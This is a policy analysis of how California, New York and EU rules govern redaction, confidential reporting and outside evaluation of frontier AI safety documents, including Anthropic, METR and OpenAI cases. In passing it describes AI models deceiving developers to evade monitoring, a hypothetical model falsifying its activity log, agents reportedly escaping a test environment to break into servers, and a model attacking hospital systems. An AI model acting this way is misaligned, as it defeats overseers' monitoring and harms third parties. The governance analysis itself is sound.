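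The headline and most of the summary remain, so readers learn that the model doubled the scores and that some requests get past the filter. The two public-safety redactions matter little to most readers, who don't need the exact phrasings to judge the risk. The trade-secret redaction matters more, because outside scientists can't tell whether the faster grading method is sound and have to take the scores on trust.

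Redacting the scores would be hard to defend. Two averages would not help an attacker or tell a rival how to build anything.

### Whether the description gives the finding away

The notes in square brackets fulfil the developer's duty to describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, meaning the type of information removed and the reason for removing it. The last note in the example also reveals a finding, that some phrasings defeat the filter, without giving the details. The publication duty requires roughly this much disclosure anyway.

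Describing a redaction can itself do serious damage. If a developer wrote "redacted: a previously unknown way to make a pathogen", a hostile reader would learn that the model had found one. The duty to describe redactions therefore applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and the developer could write "task details" instead. In an extreme case, the wording seems to let the developer omit the description entirely, much as American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. A trade secret would rarely justify this, because a rival learns little from knowing that a grading method exists.

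The pattern of redactions can also reveal a result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025. The paper accepts that if a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want greater openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If developers follow both practices, readers will learn to treat heavy redaction as a sign that the model crossed the threshold. A developer can prevent this by redacting the same types of detail whatever the result, but it will then withhold some harmless information too.

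The duty to keep the full text for five years preserves evidence for a later investigation. The statutes do not specify when the five years begin, though the obvious starting point is the date of the redaction. In that case, a developer that publishes a redacted report in January 2027 could delete the full text in January 2032 while still selling the model.

### Earlier and European versions

The redaction rules in the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act applied to a developer's written safety protocol and included stronger checks than the 2026 amendments that replaced them. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the earlier version. Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code of Practice contains a separate rule on redaction.

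| | California and New York today | New York, June 2025 text | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ground | Trade secrets, undefined | Trade secrets, defined | "Sensitive commercial information" |
| Safety and security grounds | Public safety, the developer's cybersecurity, US national security | Public safety, as far as the developer can reasonably predict the risk | Keeping safety and security measures effective |
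| Legal and privacy grounds | Federal or state law | Federal or state law, employee and customer privacy | None |
| Duty to describe removals | Yes, as far as the concern allows | No | No |
| Officials' access to the full text | No express right | On request, except for redactions that federal law requires | The AI Office receives the framework and Model Report, subject to national security laws |
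| How long the developer keeps records | Five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | At least ten years after launch for details of tests and safeguards |

The June 2025 text would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Hattingh wrote that all the state bills he reviewed, including New York's, required developers to describe their redactions, but the New York text did not. The amendment therefore gave the public a description of the redactions and removed officials' right to read the unredacted documents.

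Europe's redaction rules are looser in some respects. A signatory can remove commercially sensitive information that doesn't meet the legal test for a trade secret, and it doesn't have to mark or explain what it removes. But the AI Office normally holds the full Model Report, so it can compare the report with the published summary and challenge a misleading omission. No Californian official can do this routinely. The European public still depends on the AI Office to act, because readers of an unmarked summary can't tell that anything is missing.

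### The case against self-applied grounds, and the reply

Hattingh mainly criticizes the bills for letting developers apply a broad exception to themselves. A valid trade secret may hide what the public needs to judge a risk, such as the grading method in the example. Companies also have a reason to claim doubtful secrets, because courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after a dispute. Writing in September 2025, before the governors had signed the bills, he noted that California's was the only one of four that gave the Attorney General no access to unredacted protocols. New York has since dropped its access rule. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists trade-secret redactions and the removal of outside audits among the changes that weakened SB 53.

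He proposes two remedies. The first would bar developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The second would require developers to submit their redactions to the Attorney General, who could challenge any redaction after hearing from the company. Regulators already have comparable powers over secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals and, in several states, fracking.

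The safety and security argument for redaction is that publication can create the danger it describes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a report on biological testing may teach readers something harmful or draw their attention to a possible misuse. It would publish broad methods, main results and limitations, but share full threat models only with trusted experts and agencies. It would disclose specific weaknesses only to those who need to act on them, at least until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The Forum's members benefit from this discretion, but the argument is sound because nobody can withdraw a working bypass once it is online.

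This reply justifies the public-safety ground much better than the trade-secret ground. Hattingh's exception would not affect safety redactions, so the developer in the example could still hide the phrasings but might have to explain its grading method. The reply also doesn't justify denying officials access, since the Forum's own most restrictive tier can include government agencies. A state office that held many developers' secrets would be a target for theft and would need expert staff. Officials could reduce the risk of theft by reading documents at the developer's premises, as Illinois allows developers to require of auditors.

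Waiting may make the trade-secret ground for redaction harder to narrow. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, which can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court found that publishing pesticide data could be a taking if the company had submitted the data under a promise of secrecy, but not if it had submitted them after the law changed. Hattingh fears that an unqualified right to redact will create a similar expectation of secrecy among AI developers. California's clause has been in force since January 2026, so a legislature that adds a public-interest exception now would face less legal risk if it applied the exception only to information that developers produce after the change.

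## What developers have published and withheld so far

Large developers have worked under SB 53's publication duties for most of a year. Where outsiders have seen the full version of a safety document, the developer had usually published the main conclusion and withheld much of the evidence. Most of these cases involve Anthropic, because it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read confidential material and publicly describe what was missing. Other developers may withhold more or less than Anthropic, but few outsiders can tell.

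### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, Anthropic added a separate framework to comply with the law. Keeping two documents may have a legal advantage, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks the framework the law requires, but perhaps not if it breaks a more ambitious voluntary policy.

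Most test results appear in system cards. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these reports had at first seemed of doubtful value, but that the August edition was persuasive because it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. This praise applies only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

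Developers' safety work varies widely in quality, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers graded AI companies in six areas. Anthropic came first overall and in five areas, partly because it was relatively open. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, with a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, and Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules.

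These grades measure safety practice in general, not compliance with SB 53, and a company can fail on safety while publishing everything the law requires. A compliance study would have to compare each document with the statute, but nobody has settled what the statute requires. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

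### One report in two versions

The public can rarely compare a published safety document with the confidential version. Anthropic's August Risk Report is an exception, because METR read the private version and later wrote about it. The European AI Office can often compare the two, but it has to keep the full version confidential.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would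 have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false on the company's own figures, but it left out the company's private uncertainty about whether it remained below the line. Someone who reads "not yet" will probably assume that the company is confident.

The difference matters because developers use figures like this to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

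It would be hard to show that the gap between the two versions violates SB 53. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, but its list of catastrophic harms does not include faster AI research. A prosecutor would have to argue that faster research makes one of the listed harms, such as a model escaping its developer's control, materially more likely. Anthropic could answer that it had published its central estimate honestly.

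### The evidence METR could not publish

METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, for a total workload equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

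METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

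Readers received a headline, a summary and a good deal of statistical detail. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the report's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

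Of the grounds for redaction in the state laws, this reason is closest to trade secrets. Anthropic could also present it as a safety argument, since helping every rival speed up might increase the danger that METR was measuring. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which counted for more.

The state laws did not govern these redactions, however, because the assessment was METR's own document. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed Anthropic to redact material, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which serves roughly the same purpose as the statutory duty to describe redactions. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect.

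The missing evidence might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. That uncertainty strengthens the case for letting more experts see the evidence, since a second group might well reach a different number. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, readers could reasonably have taken METR's word for the result.

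### Withholding without redacting

The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a developer withholds. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of the report. METR read all five and discussed the redactions in its review.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explained that Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey. Anthropic summarised the survey in a few lines and left out the rest. Redaction clauses do not prevent such omissions. A simple count of redactions would make this report look more open than the Sabotage Risk Report, because it contained none on which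 Anthropic asked METR to comment.

Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied heavily on a staff survey to argue that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. It asked 16 employees whether the model could fill such a job within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them thought so. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card that five of them first gave other answers, then changed or clarified them after the company contacted them.

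METR learned from confidential correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It told Anthropic that the published claim was inaccurate, and dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR's more serious criticism was of the questionnaire, which it had also seen. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. The survey's title also referred to the danger level it was meant to rule out, and a heading described abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards reassuring answers.

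METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report. That evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of credible accounts, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic published.

In this case, the omission hid how weak the support for a reassuring result was, rather than hiding a dangerous one. The sentence about the 16 employees, at least once Anthropic had corrected it, would have satisfied a law that requires only a summary of results.

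### A complaint against OpenAI

The best-known allegation that a developer broke SB 53 was based on public documents. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards designed to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model and alleged that the company had released it without those safeguards.

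OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards, and did not claim to have applied them. It read the framework as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card.

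The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, while an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that a company that finds its own rules unclear should clarify them before it releases a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was unclear.

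The legal question is what the framework required on the day of release, since a developer must publish and justify any material change to it. A note in a system card can clarify the framework's existing wording, and OpenAI presented its note as a clarification. But if that wording plainly required the safeguards, the note was an unacknowledged attempt to change the rule. The autonomy tests matter only if OpenAI's reading is right.

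California's Attorney General has not publicly taken a side. The office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal for prosecutors, but it means the public would not learn if the office never investigated the complaint. If the office did investigate and accepted OpenAI's reading, other developers would not know that they could interpret their own frameworks in the same way.

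The complaint shows that publication can work. The Midas Project had no inside access, but it could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published both its promises and an account of what it did. The complaint also gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

State attorneys general can also demand answers without a frontier AI law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a letter that a coalition of attorneys general sent to OpenAI after an AI security breach. The coalition asserted that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, among other laws. Such laws exist across the country and don't depend on a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. But officials use them to get information after something has gone wrong, and the answers go to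 those officials.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Contracts decide what outside evaluators may publish. They restrict the evaluator and leave the developer free to publish the same information.

In the first half of 2026, developers could still block some reports. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review of its February Risk Report and a right to redact sensitive information, but used neither. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

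Developers' power to veto reports makes the published record harder to interpret even if they never use it, because readers cannot tell how many reports were blocked. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed a missing report if Anthropic had vetoed it.

METR used a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public information that METR could use in a joint public report. This let METR base public conclusions on unreleased models, which the state laws' transparency reports would not cover, but it also let each company decide which of its secrets could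 support those conclusions.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff.

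Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the acceleration assessment that METR published three weeks after the announcement. That right is broader than some descriptions suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), for example, refers to redactions of "certain sensitive findings". Anthropic no longer had a veto, so it could not suppress METR's headline conclusion, but it did redact most of the best evidence for it.

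OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms differ between evaluators.

| Evaluation | Developer's power to block it | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February Risk Report | General veto | Sensitive information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything |
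| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Could block conclusions based on non-public information | Confidential material and intellectual property | METR disclosed OpenAI's right to block |
| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic | None | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | None announced | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
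| Transluce at OpenAI | None announced; Transluce has editorial control | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

In September, Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It will have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

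OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors included time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is sensible when an evaluator has found a working way around a safeguard, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a model deceives its testers, because readers could not use that fact alone to cause harm, and customers might want to know it before they adopt the model.

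Apollo Research agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, before it could publish this.

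The rule protects OpenAI from careless, mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company decline to confirm accurate ones. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

The contract term that bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models has larger consequences. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish its findings about the undeployed GPT-6.1 Astra. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could not publish the result. The full findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's management but does not have to report to the public.

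Apollo's pilot at OpenAI may reveal more. Six Apollo staff will spend four months there with access to selected unreleased models. Apollo plans two public reports, one on how models behave when OpenAI uses them internally. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

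## Confidential reports to American and European authorities

Developers send authorities some of the evidence they leave out of their public documents. The European AI Office can obtain nearly everything a developer knows about a model on the EU market, whereas the offices in California and New York receive short summaries and notices of a few kinds of incident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) defends confidential disclosure because it lets regulators examine trade secrets without making them public. But if an official overlooks a problem in a confidential report, no outsider can point it out.

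### What authorities learn about a model

Large developers must send California, and from 2027 New York, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including models that nobody outside the company can use. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state office in writing. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the RAISE amendments, requires New York's office to agree to the change.

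OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September and did not have to publish anything about it. But if OpenAI used the model for its own work and assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it had to send California a summary of that assessment. The summary could still contain little detail, because neither California nor New York sets a minimum length or gives its office an express right to see the full assessment, though New York's office could ask for more by rule.

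In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including test results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the article as sending more sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Relying on requests is a weakness because officials need to know what to ask for.

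Signatories of the Code of Practice solve much of that problem by giving the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, a Model Report contains:

- every test result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
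- the safeguards and their limitations;
- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the developer's plans for improving the model over the next six months.

In the biological example, the AI Office would receive the scores, the marking scheme and a sample of the model's answers. It would also learn that some phrasings get past the filter, and it could request more samples. The report must also summarise new model designs that materially improve efficiency, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A breach of the AI Office's files would therefore expose far more than a breach of California's.

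Under the Code, signatories may redact the Model Report they send to the AI Office only on the basis of national security law, not to protect trade secrets. They must give the AI Office their frameworks unredacted, with no stated exception for national security. They may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires. An American secrecy law could therefore justify redactions in a Model Report but not, under the Code, in an incident report.

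A signatory can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer judged the risks acceptable, but it need not include the test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before any European official sees those results.

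A signatory must also update the Model Report if a discovery after launch, such as a user finding a way past the biological filter, materially undermines the report's justification for accepting the risk. It should finish the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, a signatory must normally provide an update at least every six months.

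Not every developer has made these promises. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers Model Reports, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still answer requests for documentation and report serious incidents, because those duties are in the Act itself.

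The AI Office may struggle to read everything it receives. According to Soares, 38 of the office's 145 staff were on its AI safety team in July 2026. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had endorsed a safety unit of 100, and assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the heaviest duties. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

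### When an event becomes a reportable incident

All frontier developers, large and small, must report critical safety incidents to the state offices. California and New York recognise the same four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
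- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Article 3(49), as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A single death meets this definition, whereas the American definition of catastrophic risk requires far more deaths.

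Two hypothetical incidents show how far these definitions diverge. In the first, a model writing code for its own developer finds that a monitoring program reads its activity log. The model writes false entries to hide that it opened files it was told to leave alone. Engineers notice the next morning, before any harm occurs.

The developer must report this event to California and New York if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The better reading is that the developer should report it, because a model that falsifies its own logs could hide worse things the same way. However, the condition leaves the developer some room to stay silent by arguing that the files were harmless. In Europe, nobody suffered harm, so the event isn't a serious incident. It may count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but didn't. A signatory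 has no separate duty to report a near miss by a fixed date, although it may have to update its Model Report.

In the second event, hackers copy a frontier model's weights from a company's servers, and nobody is injured. California and New York do not require a report, because unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap because a thief can remove the model's safeguards and use it for months before anyone can trace an injury to the theft, and a report would be most useful during those months.

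The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including theft of a model's weights by a person or by the model itself. A signatory could object that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident overrides the Code's wording and requires harm. The objection is weak because stealing an asset worth billions is arguably serious harm to property. A five-day deadline for theft would also make little sense if signatories only had to report it once someone was hurt.

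In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53's definitions did not cover the intrusion, Pho reported. Under the Code, a signatory would have to report a serious cyberattack within five days if it involved a model on the EU market. The Digital SME Alliance, a European business association quoted by Soares, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". But the AI Office must treat any incident report as confidential, so the lack of a public response does not show that it was unaware of the intrusion.

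### One incident and all its deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer learns that it has lost control of one of its models. The model has broken into a Dutch hospital group's computers and irreversibly destroyed the system that runs the group's intensive-care wards. One patient has died and others are in immediate danger. The developer has signed the Code, and the model also operates in New York.

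| Latest date | Time allowed | Recipient | What triggers the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, under both state laws |
| 3 March | 2 days | AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | 72 hours | New York's office | Any critical safety incident |
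| 6 March | 5 days | AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| 11 March | 10 days | AI Office | A death |
| 16 March | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | Any critical safety incident |
| 16 March | 15 days | AI Office | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules |
| 31 March, then every four weeks | Four weeks after the initial report | AI Office | The incident remains unresolved |
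| 29 June | 60 days after resolution | AI Office | The developer resolves the incident on 30 April |

A single report on 3 March would meet all four of the Code's deadlines for initial reports. The later deadlines matter for incidents that, for example, cause a death but don't damage infrastructure. The reports may also have to go to national authorities in the EU.

Reporting periods can start at different times. California's starts on the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. The Code's starts when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A developer that spends two weeks confirming that its model was responsible could therefore miss the New York and EU deadlines while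 arguing that California's reporting period has only just begun.

The 24-hour report need not go to a state office. A developer that has called the police should probably still file with both states' offices, because neither statute clearly treats an emergency call as a substitute for filing. Each office may designate a federal reporting regime that it will accept in place of its own.

The reports also differ in depth, so California could receive much less information than the AI Office about the same incident. A state report contains the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. The AI Office's initial report covers seven topics, including the chain of events and the victims, and the final report adds a root-cause analysis.

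The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticises the template because it seems to lack a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The commentary also notes that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether that principle will hold in practice. A developer may fear that a candid root-cause analysis will be used against it, and the Code does not promise immunity.

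### What European officials may disclose

Article 78 of the AI Act, the confidentiality rule for officials and their experts, protects trade secrets, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work and must delete it once they no longer need it.

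The article lets officials disclose a finding without its details, because its fourth paragraph preserves their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore warn hospitals that a model can break into a common type of records system, without explaining how it does so. Officials can also share confidential reports with one another, but must consult the national authority that supplied the information before disclosing it further. They can share reports with countries outside the EU only under agreements that guarantee confidentiality.

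Confidential reports can also become public through Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-access law. Any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company wrote. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is a public interest in release. If these grounds cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

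It is unclear how Article 78 fits with this right. EU legislators can expressly exclude confidential information from public access, as they did for the anti-money-laundering authority in the European Union's *Article 96 Access to documents* (2024). The European Ombudsman notes that the European Central Bank's access rules are also stricter than the general regulation, in particular to protect information that EU law makes confidential. Article 78 contains no express exclusion, so the Commission would probably have to justify a refusal under Regulation 1049/2001.

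The EU's courts allow the Commission to refuse requests for documents from merger, cartel and state-aid cases by presuming that release would cause harm, without examining each one. A developer would argue for the same presumption for Model Reports, because it submits them on the understanding that they will stay confidential.

The precedent from medicines is less favourable to developers. In January 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release clinical study reports over the manufacturers' objections, because the companies had not shown specifically how release would harm them. Like a clinical study report, a Model Report contains the evidence for a product's safety. No court has ruled on a request for a Model Report, but on the same reasoning a journalist who asked for the biological test might obtain the average scores, though not the phrasings that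 defeat the filter.

### Evaluations and investigations by the Commission

The European Commission can also produce its own findings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explains how the Commission may test a model under the AI Act. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the developer's employees have. This is more access than Transluce has in its voluntary pilot at OpenAI.

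The Commission may require the developer to switch off logs that record what the testers do, which stops the developer from training its model to pass the tests. Officials could then learn something about a model that its developer does not know, such as a prompt that makes it reveal how to build a weapon. The developer can't fix such a weakness until it learns of it, so the Commission would have to tell the company before the secrecy did more harm than good.

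The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. They must keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. They gain legally enforceable access but give up the publication rights that METR and Apollo Research negotiated in their contracts with developers.

The independence rules may make experienced evaluators harder to appoint. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with the provider concerned or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI during 2026. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but a developer could cite it when objecting to the appointment. If the Commission applied the rule strictly, it might exclude the few people who already know how to test the most capable models.

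Confidential information can also spread during an investigation that could lead to a fine. Once the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer has a right to see the evidence. If the Commission accuses a developer of weak testing and relies on a rival's test results for comparison, the accused developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with the rival's business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, but they may not show it to their client and may use it only for the case and related proceedings.

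The Commission may require a company that claims confidentiality to justify the claim for each document or passage, provide a redacted version and describe each redaction. If the company ignores the request, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. This is stricter than the American redaction rules, under which no official normally checks a developer's claims.

The Commission may also reject a valid claim if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information no sooner than a week after notifying the company of it. The company would have little time to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision.

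These rules cover information that the Commission obtains for a formal proceeding. They don't clearly apply to a Model Report that a signatory filed months earlier for routine supervision. A developer under investigation therefore has a more detailed procedure for protecting its secrets than one that has only filed its regular report.

### What American officials may disclose

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from protected employees. The California Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption covers incident reports only if they are submitted to the Office. A county sheriff who receives a developer's 24-hour report would need another exemption, such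 as the one for investigative records, to withhold it.

An exemption allows officials to refuse a request but does not usually forbid them to publish. California's need-to-know rule for summaries of internal risk effectively rules out publication, but SB 53 has no equivalent for incident reports. It does name the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as permitted recipients of those reports. This list suggests that legislators did not intend the office to publish whole reports, although the statute does not explicitly forbid it.

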